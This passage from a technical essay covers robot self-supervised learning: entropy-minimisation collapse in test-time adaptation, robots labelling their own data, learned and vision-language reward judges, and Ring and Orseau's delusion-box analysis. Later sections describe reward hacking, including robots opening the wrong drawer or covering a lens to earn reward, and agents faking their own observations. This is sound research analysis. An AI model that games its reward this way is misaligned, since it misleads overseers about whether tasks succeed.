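All four answers are still right when adaptation begins. Gradient descent then removes the bias introduced by the haze if the scores are strong, but increases it if they are weak, until the door is also classified as a chair and the entropy approaches zero. In this example, the threshold between the two outcomes is a confidence of about 82 per cent without haze. Even with strong scores, collapse would give a lower entropy than the correct offset, which leaves 0.19 nats per image, but gradient descent doesn't reach collapse when it starts near the correct offset.

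Real networks have many more weights, but Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) saw a similar split in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. They ran entropy minimisation on photographs with added noise. The network adapted well at a moderate noise level, but at the highest level it ended up assigning every image to the same class. As this collapse began, the gradients suddenly grew very large and then dropped almost to zero, leaving little to move the network out of its collapsed state.

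### Small batches and long stretches of the same thing

Niu and colleagues list three conditions in which adaptation often fails: small batches, mixed types of corruption, and a stream in which some classes are much more common than others. A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), lists the same three. A robot is likely to meet all of them. It may have to react to one frame at a time, and it can spend ten minutes in a corridor where almost everything it sees is a door.

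Much of the trouble comes from the normalisation layers. Suppose a channel is 1 when the image shows a door and 0 otherwise. If half the images in a batch show doors, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5 for doors and −0.5 for the rest. In the corridor every image shows a door, so the average is 1 and subtracting it leaves 0, which removes the evidence for a door.

Niu and colleagues found that networks that normalise each image separately were more stable under all three conditions. However, the collapse under heavy noise happened in a network of this kind. Removing the batch average eliminates one source of failure, but the cost function still has the degenerate solution.

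### Falling below the network that never adapted

Adaptation can also fail over long runs, which early tests were too short to show. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called Continuously Changing Corruptions, or CCC, with 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions, and over successive images one fades out while the other grows, much as fog might turn to rain. The researchers chose the corruption strengths so that an unadapted network's accuracy would stay about the same throughout. They tested every combination of three difficulty levels, three speeds of change and three corruption orders, for a total of 27 runs.

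They call a method collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the network that never adapts. The table gives average accuracy on an older test a tenth as long and on two levels of CCC:

| Method | Older test | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculating *μ* and *σ* only | 31.5% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA (skips uncertain images) | 43.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
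| EATA (ETA plus a penalty for changing weights) | 41.8% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| CoTTA (restores a few weights at every step) | 34.0% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| RDumb (ETA plus periodic resets) | 46.5% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA looked like one of the best methods on the older test but was among the worst on the longer one. An engineer who tried it for an afternoon could reasonably have put it on a robot, only for the robot to become nearly blind some time later. Recalculating *μ* and *σ*, which involves no cost function, improved on the unadapted network at every level and never collapsed.

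EATA was the only earlier learning method that stayed above the unadapted network in these runs. With a vision transformer, another type of network, it scored 38.5 per cent on the medium level, below the unadapted network's 42.0 per cent.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated the test with newer methods. On the hard level, seven of the 13 earlier methods and combinations did worse than no adaptation, including several published since 2023. One of the seven was EATA, which scored 0.8 per cent, compared with the 8.7 per cent that Press and colleagues had measured. On the easy and medium levels, EATA did slightly better than in the older paper, so the new version may have adapted more aggressively. Either way, a method's safety seems to depend on implementation details.

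### What each remedy assumes about the images

The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that errors can accumulate under entropy minimisation. Most remedies are meant to slow this accumulation, and each relies on an assumption about the incoming images that a robot can't check.

Skipping uncertain images is the most common. ETA ignores any image whose entropy is above 2.76 nats, where the maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.91. The calculation with the haze shows why this might help, since weak scores are the ones that enlarge a bias. It assumes that the network's mistakes are mostly among its uncertain answers. A confident mistake passes the filter, and once a network has collapsed, all its answers are confident. ETA's 1.1 per cent on the medium level shows how little the filter does by itself over a long run. (ETA also skips images whose predictions resemble the average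 of earlier ones, which didn't save it either.)

Keeping the weights near their original values helped much more. EATA differs from ETA only in penalising movement away from those values, and this raised accuracy on the medium level from 1.1 to 35.4 per cent. The penalty relies on the right weights for the new conditions being close to the old ones. Tent relies on something similar by restricting which weights can change, but changing even that small share was enough for it to collapse.

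Niu and colleagues look for flat minima, in a method called SAR. Instead of the entropy at the current weights *θ*, it reduces the highest entropy found within a small distance *ρ* of them:

max *H*(*θ* + *ε*), for all ‖*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ*

If the entropy hardly changes nearby, one misleading image can't push the network far. This is a sensible defence against occasional bad images, but it's less clear why it would help if every image misled the network in the same direction. SAR also skips uncertain images, and it resets the network when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low, so an unusually good score on the cost function counts as a sign of failure. In Lim and colleagues' tests, SAR scored higher than the unadapted network at all three levels, though only just on the hard one (2.0 per cent against 1.3).

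Another approach to preventing collapse rewards a spread of answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists maximising mutual information as an alternative to plain entropy minimisation. The reward is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In a batch of five chairs and five doors, confidently labelling everything "door" scores 0 and confidently giving the correct labels scores 0.69 nats. But this reward can favour errors when the robot sees only one kind of object. If it is in a corridor and all ten images show doors, the correct labels score 0, and confidently calling half of them chairs scores 0.69. SLR, which also encourages an even spread over the classes, still collapsed on CCC, with an average of 7.7 per cent on the medium level.

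### Going back to the original weights

Press and colleagues' remedy is to restore the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, whatever has happened in between. This outperformed every other method they tested with the same network. It relies on collapse taking longer than 64,000 images and on the original network always being a decent starting point. They chose the interval by testing on held-out corruptions with known labels.

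A reset also discards anything useful the model has learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no fixed interval is likely to suit every case. Lim and colleagues show the loss by repeating the same four corruptions 20 times. With fixed resets, accuracy was 35.6 per cent in the first round and 35.8 per cent in the last. With their own method, it rose from 35.7 to 43.0 per cent.

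Their method resets only when the network's answers become unusually concentrated. The program averages the class scores over a batch, turns them into probabilities and calculates

*C* = Σ_c *p*_c log *p*_c

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. With four equally likely classes, *C* is −1.39. If one class has 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, it is −0.17. When *C* exceeds its own running average, the program restores the layers nearest the output, where errors tend to appear first, and restores more layers the larger the excess. On the hard level of CCC this reached 22.2 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent for fixed resets. Lim and colleagues call this a 44 per cent improvement, which is correct as a ratio, but the network was still wrong almost four times out of five.

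*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets when it detects change, and reports results 2 to 3 percentage points higher than RDumb's on the medium level. Each run used one million images, so this is weaker evidence about very long use.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, a program can't determine whether a network keeps giving one answer because it has collapsed or because the images all show one thing. They argue that this matters less than it seems. In their experiments, lowering the threshold caused more unnecessary resets but improved accuracy. They attribute the improvement to the fact that a batch with skewed answers pushes the weights in a bad direction even when the answers are right. The running average also adjusts if the images stay skewed. However, it would also adjust to a slow collapse, and then the reset might come late or not at all.

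All these tests use artificially corrupted photographs, in an order that the network can't influence. A robot that chose its movements to lower the entropy could also do so by facing the one object it always recognises.

### Learning to predict mistakes from a better source

In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) train a second network to predict where a robot's perception will go wrong, rather than changing the perception itself to make it more confident. The second network takes the same raw image and estimates the size or likelihood of the error. It is trained on examples of actual errors, which the robot collects without a person's help in two ways.

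One way for a robot to find its perception errors is to compare its output with that of a better sensor. In experiments, a depth camera supervised a program that estimates distance from a pair of ordinary cameras. If the program estimates that a patch of floor is 2 m away and the depth camera measures 4 m, the robot stores that patch with an error of −2 m. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, because the others can use the trained network. A slow but accurate algorithm that processes the recordings afterwards can also serve as the reference.

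The other way is to check earlier observations against later ones. A robot that tracks its position by following visual features, such as corners, can estimate its past movements more accurately once it has more frames. It can then calculate where each feature should have appeared and record how far off the observed position was. Rabiee and Biswas applied this to ORB-SLAM, a widely used program that builds a map while locating the camera in it. Their version gives less weight to features in regions where it predicts large errors.

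| Test | Measure | ORB-SLAM | With error prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on a campus | Distance between tracking failures | 357 m | 621 m |
| Wheeled robot on a campus | Error in movement | 9.20% | 5.85% |
| EuRoC (recordings from a flying robot) | Error in movement | 5.64% | 4.74% |
| KITTI (driving) | Error in movement | 0.77% | 0.77% |

The gain was large on the campus recordings, which include glare, reflections and moving people, but there was none on KITTI, where ORB-SLAM rarely has trouble. The network learned to give less weight to the robot's own moving shadow, although no one had labeled shadows as a problem. However, in two simulated drives with fast turns, the new version lost track more often than the original because it had discounted features on the road surface and had too few others to follow.

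The depth camera is an independent check on the stereo program, but its readings can still be wrong. A depth camera and a pair of ordinary cameras might both see through a glass door, and the robot would then record the wrong distance as correct because they agree. The risk of shared errors is greater with an offline algorithm that uses the same images as the stereo program, because glare can ruin a frame for both programs.

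The reference may also be missing where the robot needs it most. Rabiee and Biswas say that the robot collects depth errors when the better sensor is available, such as indoors. For the position tracker, they kept only stretches where its estimate of movement agreed statistically with that of a laser-based system, so stretches where the tracker's estimate was badly wrong produced no training examples. They reply that small errors are common and give the network enough to learn from. The shadow, for instance, causes errors every day but a complete failure only when most of the visible features lie on it.

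They also consider whether the error predictor might fail on the same images as the perception it checks. They argue that the predictor's job is easier, because noticing that an image is too dark is easier than measuring distances in it. This is convincing for darkness but less so for objects that neither network has seen before. In a simulated neighbourhood absent from the training data, the predictor's F-1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Using disagreement among three copies of the depth network as the warning sign scored 0.72 in both places but took about 15 times as long to run.

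The error predictor is trained for one perception program, and Rabiee and Biswas note that it needs retraining when that program changes. A robot that also adapted its vision by minimising entropy would change the program after every batch. The predictor would then be out of date, unless the better sensor was still there to provide new examples to retrain it.

### Matching a new view to stored features

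A robot's vision can also adapt to fit a controller that already works. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) divides a trained robot into an encoder and a controller that turns the encoder's representations into movements. Before deployment, the robot moves at random and stores the resulting representations. It moves at random again in its new surroundings, and the encoder changes until its output resembles the stored collection, while the controller stays frozen. The robot gets no reward at any point in this process.

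Two cost terms guide the encoder's training. The first uses a discriminator, a network that learns to tell new representations from stored ones, while the encoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable. The second is the prediction error of two networks trained on the stored data. One predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, and the other predicts the action from two successive representations.

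Yoneda and colleagues tested the terms separately on nine simulated tasks. The figures are average rewards, which the robots never saw:

| Change in the scene | No adaptation | Both terms | Matching only | Prediction error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| New colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| New camera position | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

Nearly all the improvement came from matching. Training on the prediction error alone made the robots perform worse than leaving them unchanged. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that the new representations were too different from those the prediction networks had been trained on for the gradients to be useful.

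In another experiment, a controller trained in simulation operated a real UR-5 robot arm, which had to reach a red disc on a table using only a camera image. Without adaptation, the arm kept moving its gripper to an edge of the table wherever the disc was, and it succeeded in three of 20 attempts (15 per cent). After adaptation, it succeeded in about 18 of 20 (90 per cent), an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance.

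The stored collection prevents collapse, because a constant output would look nothing like it, but it doesn't determine which representation each image gets. If the disc is on the left as often as on the right, an encoder that swapped the two sides would produce the same overall collection. The prediction error wouldn't reveal the swap either, since the disc stays put whatever the arm does. The arm would then reach for the wrong side. This evidently didn't happen, probably because the encoder started out close enough to the correct mapping.

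Matching also assumes that the robot has the same task and meets much the same situations as before. If the disc were now always on the left, matching would still push the encoder to report it on the right half the time, just as a class-balancing reward leads a robot to report chairs in a corridor that has only doors. Performance did not rise steadily as the encoder adapted, so a robot without rewards couldn't tell which version to keep.

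## Robots that label their own data and judge their own success

A robot that adapts its vision using images alone cannot check whether the new version is right, but a robot with an arm sometimes can, because it can act on what it sees and record what happens, as in Sutton's example of testing a chair by sitting on it. Every attempt then produces an image labeled "worked" or "failed" without a person's help. The quality of these labels depends on how the robot decides whether an attempt worked. Some robots use a simple physical test. Many newer ones use a trained network that scores the camera images, and a robot can raise that score without doing the task.

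### Learning where to press and pull

In *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*, Nguyen and Kemp (2012) worked with a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, mostly in a house that Georgia Tech built for research. The robot learned to operate two light switches, two rocker switches and two drawers. When the PR2 drove back to the same place, its position varied by about 2 cm, and a light switch is only 0.8 cm wide. A robot that repeated a recorded movement would therefore usually miss, so the PR2 had to learn to see where to act.

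For each device the robot trained two classifiers, one for each direction (on and off, or open and close). A classifier takes the part of the image around a point and predicts whether the action will work there. Training went as follows:

1. The robot drives up to the device, takes a photograph and a laser scan, and picks random points around the device.
2. It cuts out image patches of four sizes around each point and compresses them to a list of 50 numbers.
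3. It chooses the point about which the current classifier is least certain and carries out the action there.
4. A test decides whether the action worked, and the robot retrains the classifier with the new example.
5. After a success, the robot practises the opposite action, which returns the device to its earlier state.

The last step matters because a robot that can open a drawer but not close it gets only one success to learn from.

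The researchers wrote a separate test for each kind of device. For switches, the robot compares the average brightness of camera images from before and after the action, and counts a large difference as success. To open a drawer, the gripper has to pull for at least 10 cm while in contact with the handle. To close one, it has to push for at least 10 cm without losing contact, so pushing on a closed drawer counts as a failure. None of these tests uses the classifier that the robot is training, so predicting success for a patch of bare wall doesn't affect the test's result.

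Each classifier needed between 51 and 145 examples, with a median of 77. The robot succeeded at the first attempt in 100 of 110 test trials. In the other ten, it detected the failure, retrained using that failure as an example, and succeeded at the second attempt. The classifiers also picked out sensible places, marking the handle for opening a drawer and most of the front for closing it.

Nguyen and Kemp found that even with good labels, training often produced a degenerate classifier that always predicted failure. Most points around a switch are the wrong place to press, so such a classifier is right most of the time. For one switch, 76 of 116 examples were failures, so it would be 66 per cent accurate. They fixed this by penalizing each missed success more heavily, in proportion to how rare successes were. With 40 successes, each miss then carries 1.9 times the penalty of a false alarm,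 and always predicting failure carries the same total penalty as always predicting success.

The robot trained without help except when its batteries ran low, but people had done a lot of preparation. They programmed the movements and the tests, drove the robot to each device, pointed at the device with a laser, and chose eight places in the room from which the robot practised its approach. They also labelled one image of a light switch by hand to choose the classifier's settings.

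The tests miss some mistakes too. On one chest of drawers, the classifier marked the lower handle as well as the upper one, because pulling either for 10 cm passes the test. The robot would presumably also pass the brightness test if someone else turned on a lamp at the right moment.

### A built-in detector for hands

A robot cannot learn to recognise some things, such as people's hands, by pressing or pulling them. Hands matter to any robot that works near people, but they are small in the image and change shape constantly. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) asked how infants learn to recognise hands so early, and built a program that learns to recognise them from unlabelled video.

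The program starts with a crude detector for what they call mover events, in which something moves up to a stationary thing and changes it. It divides the video into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and looks for a square that

- stays still for at least 2 seconds,
- has motion flow into it and out again within 1 second,
- stays still for another 2 seconds, and
- looks different from before.

A hand that picks up a cup does all of this, while a person who walks past leaves the square looking the same. The detector contains no description of a hand. When the detector finds an event, the program cuts out the surrounding area, tracks it for 2 seconds and stores the pictures as presumed examples of hands.

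About 65 per cent of these examples really showed hands. Ullman and colleagues compared this with other ways of picking out 2,500 image regions without labels:

| How the program chose the regions | Share that showed hands |
|---|---|
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object of any kind | 0.2% |
| Features most informative about whether a person is present | 1.8% |
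| Regions with the most motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

Marblestone and colleagues use this experiment to argue that generic criteria miss faint but important things. The third row is the strongest evidence because it uses mutual information, one of those criteria. Hands give little information about whether a person is in the picture, and a torso or a head gives much more, so the criterion misses hands.

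Marblestone and colleagues use the name "bootstrap cost functions" for the inborn rules that could direct learning to such things. For faces, a rule that detects two dark dots above a line might be enough to start with. Their example from animals is the indigo bunting, which memorises the constellations in the nest and later navigates by them. The nestling has no use for the stars yet, so its current needs would not lead it to learn them.

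The table supports the argument for the criteria it covers, all from 2012 or earlier. It doesn't show that a much larger generic learner would also miss hands. V-JEPA 2, for example, did well on a group of labelled tests that included hand gestures.

### How the pupil can exceed its teacher

In Ullman and colleagues' work, 97 per cent of the classifier's most confident detections were hands, even though a third of its training examples were wrong. These detections covered just 2 per cent of all the hands in the videos, so for every 1,000 hands, the classifier found about 20 and made less than one false detection.

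One likely reason is that the wrong examples have little in common. Suppose 65 of 100 pictures show hands and the other 35 show 35 different things. Whatever the hands share then appears 65 times and everything else once, so the classifier gives its highest scores to hands. If all 35 wrong pictures showed the same toy train, the classifier would learn to detect the train too. RANSAC, which filters out bad matches between two views in a similar way, has the same weakness. Similarly, Ullman and colleagues predict that an infant who often saw a mechanical device move objects would come to expect of it what infants normally expect of hands.

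The other reason, which Marblestone and colleagues stress, is that the classifier uses different evidence from the mover detector that trains it. The detector can find a hand only while the hand is moving something. The classifier works from a single picture, so it can also recognise a hand that is waving or resting on a table.

The program also trains a context classifier, which finds the hand by following a chain of features from the face along the arm. The context and appearance classifiers then supply training examples to each other. If an arm is in a familiar position, the context classifier can find the hand even when the fingers form an unfamiliar shape, and the appearance classifier learns the new shape. If a familiar-looking hand is on an arm in an unfamiliar position, the context classifier learns the new position. After three rounds, the two classifiers performed nearly as well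 as the same classifiers trained on labels made by people.

The program also used mover events to learn to tell where people are looking. People tend to look at an object just before they pick it up, so the program took a picture of the face at the start of each event and labeled it with the direction from the face to the event. On faces of people it had never seen, its estimates were nearly as accurate as those of two human observers. The test was somewhat easier than real life, because it left out faces that the detector missed and faces that both observers misjudged by more than 30 degrees.

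The researchers supplied a ready-made face detector, a way to track moving regions, and the assumptions that hands connect to faces and that people look at what they handle. They filmed with a stationary camera, and most of the useful events came from actors moving objects on a table. The program processed recordings, so it could not influence its input. A robot rewarded for every mover event, however, could keep producing them by nudging a cup with its own gripper.

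### When a classifier provides the reward

Success in many tasks is harder to detect than a change in brightness. For example, it is hard to write a program that checks whether a cloth is draped properly over an object, but easy to photograph a properly draped cloth. Engineers therefore train a classifier on pictures of success and failure and use the classifier's output as the robot's reward, usually in the form log *p*(success | image).

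A classifier's errors matter much more when its judgments are used to reward a robot during training. Suppose a classifier recognises every real success and wrongly accepts only one failure in 100, while the untrained robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it would reward 100 real successes and 999 failures. The classifier is 99 per cent accurate, but 91 per cent of the attempts it rewards are failures. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the robot will mostly learn to repeat whatever produced the false successes.

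The problem of misjudged success gets worse as training goes on. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe how a policy can reach situations unlike any in the classifier's training pictures, where the classifier's output may be high even though the robot has failed. Preventing this in advance would require collecting examples of failure that cover everything the robot could see.

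In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) let the robot collect the examples of failure itself. After each round of practice, VICE retrains the classifier with the user's pictures as successes and the robot's own recent experience as failures. If the robot finds an image that fools the classifier, that image soon becomes a training example of failure and stops earning reward. The robot's real successes are also labeled as failures, so the classifier's formula has to account for how likely the robot was to take each action. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE usually needed about 50,000 example images of success and millions of steps of practice, which is too many for most real robots.

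Singh and colleagues instead had the robot ask a person, between 25 and 75 times per training run. At fixed intervals, the robot showed the user the image with the highest predicted success since the last question, and the user said whether it was a success. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, which had worked for the PR2, gave poor results. The PR2 had to learn the boundary between success and failure, and it was not rewarded for high predictions. A policy trained on a classifier's output is rewarded for them, so the errors that matter are failures that the classifier confidently labels as successes. With the user's answers about the highest-scoring images, robots learned to drape cloth, put books on a shelf and push mugs onto a coaster in one to four hours of practice.

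### Vision-language models as judges

Newer systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. Given a video of the attempt and an instruction such as "open the drawer", it returns a score, so engineers don't have to train a new classifier for each task.

The scores can be badly wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robots, on videos of real attempts. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the drawer as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a vision-language model's scores for a task called Assemble-Nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

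Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, made a much broader comparison, with 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm. Each policy started with random movements and had no reward except the model's estimate of its progress. With their own model, SOLE-R1, the policies reached a success rate of at least 50 per cent on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 they did so on seven, and with Gemini 3 Pro on five. (Both general models have since had successors, which may judge video better.)

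Schroeder and colleagues then compared perceived success, the model's highest reported progress, with true success. If both are low, the reward was too weak or noisy for the policy to learn from. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has hacked the reward. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1 failed more often because its reward was too weak or noisy. This difference may matter more than the number of tasks solved when nobody is checking the robot, because a low score on a failed task at least gives the robot a reason to keep trying.

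All the models made three kinds of mistakes. They missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave moderate credit for scenes that looked nearly right, for instance because the object was close to its target.

To make their model harder to fool, Schroeder and colleagues trained it on bad attempts as well as good ones. In simulation they inserted random movements into expert demonstrations. For real videos they played some stretches backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. When they trained a version on expert demonstrations with only simple reversals, reward hacking increased substantially. Training on failures resembles what VICE does, except that here the failures are in the training data before the robot starts to practise. The method also required outside information, since the progress labels came from the simulator's record of where everything was or, for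 real videos, from how much of the demonstration had passed.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In these experiments, true success stayed low when a policy hacked its reward, so measuring true success would have revealed the hacking. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which success and hacking rise together.

They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability of success. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table. The last row shows a repaired version of the reward, explained below.

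| Source of the reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, repaired | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer as the reward, the real arm succeeded about as often as it did with the other rewards, but it opened the wrong drawer more than twice as often. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this difference.

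The usual test of the reward model would not have revealed the problem either. Given one successful and one failed attempt picked at random, Robometer scores the successful one higher 85 per cent of the time. If the robot opened the wrong drawer in the failed attempt, the figure is only 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because most failed attempts hardly move anything and are easy to score.

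Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the reward *r* but also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a strength *β*. The best policy then makes each possible attempt *τ* more or less common according to

*π*(*τ*) ∝ *π*₀(*τ*) e^(*r*(*τ*)/*β*)

where *π*₀ is the initial policy. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The table applies the formula with *β* = 0.5, chosen for illustration, and treats every attempt as if it earned the average score of its kind:

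| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Weight e^(*r*/*β*) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Attempts that open the right drawer and attempts that open the wrong one both become more common, while attempts that achieve nothing become rarer, even though Robometer scores the right drawer slightly higher. The results are close to the measured 27 and 25 per cent. With a training method that concentrated on the very highest scores, opening the wrong drawer became the dominant outcome and the success rate fell.

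According to this explanation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Luo and colleagues tested this on another task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a second cube alone. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one position, largely regardless of which cube was stacked. They predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks after training. In that arrangement, the share of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent, while in the other two it fell from 18 per cent to zero. The rule held in all nine cases they examined, including seven for which they had made the prediction before training.

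### Repairing the judge

A person can use the same rule to check for the problem before training. They watch between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained policy, mark those that handle the wrong object, and compare the average score of the marked attempts with that of the attempts they compete with. This is much less work than labelling the 5,040 attempts in a single training run. The check finds only mistakes that the person thinks to look for, and it doesn't fix them.

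The repair in the table works in simulation. After each attempt, the program puts every object the instruction does not name back in its original place, renders the pictures again and has Robometer score those. If the arm opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new pictures show that drawer as it was at the start, so the arm gets no reward for opening it. On the stacking task, this raised success from 19 to 82 per cent and eliminated wrong stacks. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back and a list of which objects count, and a robot learning in a real kitchen has neither. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever another object moved, but this failed on the drawers because successful attempts often nudge neighbouring drawers.

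Training less aggressively did not solve the problem. A policy opened the wrong drawer more often the further it moved from its starting point, so stopping early reduces these errors but also gives up some of the improvement.

Another remedy is to require more confidence. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which produced substantially fewer false successes than a plain yes-or-no answer. This helps if false successes score lower than real ones, but in one of Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments they scored higher. At its developers' threshold of 0.6, Robometer accepted 89 per cent of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 73 per cent of the successful ones.

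Luo and colleagues mention ensembles, which combine several reward models, only as an idea from earlier work. Their data allow a rough test of the simplest kind, which averages the models' scores, because they also scored the initial policy's attempts with a second model, RoboReward-8B. It gave attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging the two models' scores gives 0.78 and 0.56, so the combined reward would still favour opening the wrong drawer. An ensemble can correct mistakes that only some of its members make, but both models reward an arm for opening any drawer.

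More cameras or a sense of touch would help with only some errors. A side view would show that the toy monkey is above the towel, and pressure sensors in the gripper would show that the robot hasn't let go of it. But the upper drawer was already in plain view, and a handle feels much the same on either drawer. The gripper's height would distinguish the drawers if someone had told the robot how high the middle one is. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues added touch to the reward, so how much it would help in practice remains an open question.

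### Can the robot raise its score without changing the world?

This question separates the physical tests from the learned judges fairly well, though not completely:

| Test of success | A way to pass without doing the task | Does anything but the robot have to move? |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper pulls a handle for 10 cm | Open the drawer below | Yes |
| The camera image changes in brightness | Shade the lens with the arm | No |
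| A classifier recognises the image as a success | Find an unusual view that it misjudges | No |
| A vision-language model gives the video a high score | Hold the toy above the towel | Only slightly |

Like the learned judges, the PR2's brightness test depends on the camera. It worked because the robot could choose only where to carry out a fixed movement and received no reward for passing the test. A policy that could move the arm freely and was rewarded for every change in brightness might well learn to cover the lens. In the extreme case, a robot could replace its camera's view with a picture of success, which is what a delusion box allows.

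Pulling a handle for 10 cm is much harder to fake, because the robot has to move something that resists. But the robots that opened the wrong drawer did that too, and the PR2's pulling test would have counted their attempts as successes. Measurements of force and distance can't show which drawer somebody wanted open. The person with the laser pointer showed the PR2 which one, and even then some of the points it tried were on the handle below.

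## Formal results on agents that judge their own perception

A robot that shades its lens to pass a brightness test alters its input in one crude way. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an agent would do if it could alter its input in any way. Their idealised agents consider every computable world that fits their observations, and they plan perfectly. No robot can do this, but a fault that remains under perfect planning must come from the objective, so a better planner would not remove it.

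### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau use a mechanism they call the delusion box to represent any shortcut between an agent and its own sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program *d*. The world produces an observation *o*ᵉ, but the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). At first *d* passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it to change a single number or replace the whole observation.

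They compared four agents with different objectives:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | A reward that arrives as part of the observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal quickly, judged from observations | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
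| Knowledge seeker | The possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently |

For the reward seeker, let *P* be the probability that a working box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box earns 1 per step if the box exists, so its value is at least *P*. Leaving it alone earns *r̄* if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

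*P* > *P* *r̄* + (1 − *P*), which means *P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*)

The agent must be 67 per cent sure of the box when *r̄* = 0.5 and 91 per cent sure when *r̄* = 0.9. It can reach either level of certainty by experimenting.

The goal seeker needs much less certainty to choose the box, because its goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten actions and faking it takes three observations, the box is the better choice once *P* exceeds 2^(3−10), or 0.8 per cent.

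The prediction seeker resembles the parked robot and the agent in the dark room, but it can make its observations predictable anywhere, without having to find a quiet place.

A reward seeker can change only its reward and still see everything else. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can overwrite the agent's program, where blindness becomes dangerous. The prediction seeker would need to observe the world to avoid threats, but each observation risks a wrong prediction. Similarly, a robot that calculates its score from its camera images can't fake the score by altering those images without losing its view.

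### Why the knowledge seeker looks outside

The knowledge seeker's utility after a history *h* is −*ρ*(*h*), where *ρ*(*h*) is the total prior probability of the worlds that could have produced *h*. Ruling out worlds lowers *ρ* and raises the utility.

Suppose 16 worlds are equally likely at first and eight of them contain a box. An agent that fills its view with its own pictures learns only that it has a box, so *ρ* falls from 1 to 1/2 and stays there. If the agent looks at the room instead, it can eventually rule out every world but the true one, which lowers *ρ* to 1/16. In general, *ρ*(all worlds with a box) is greater than *ρ*(the true world), so looking at the room is worth more to the agent.

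Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not fully prove it. Their argument covers an agent that already knows which world it is in when it plans, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The agent is also prone to the noisy-television problem. Its possible worlds are deterministic programs, so every frame of static rules out the programs that would have shown a different frame, and *ρ* keeps falling as long as the agent watches.

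### Language models that grade themselves

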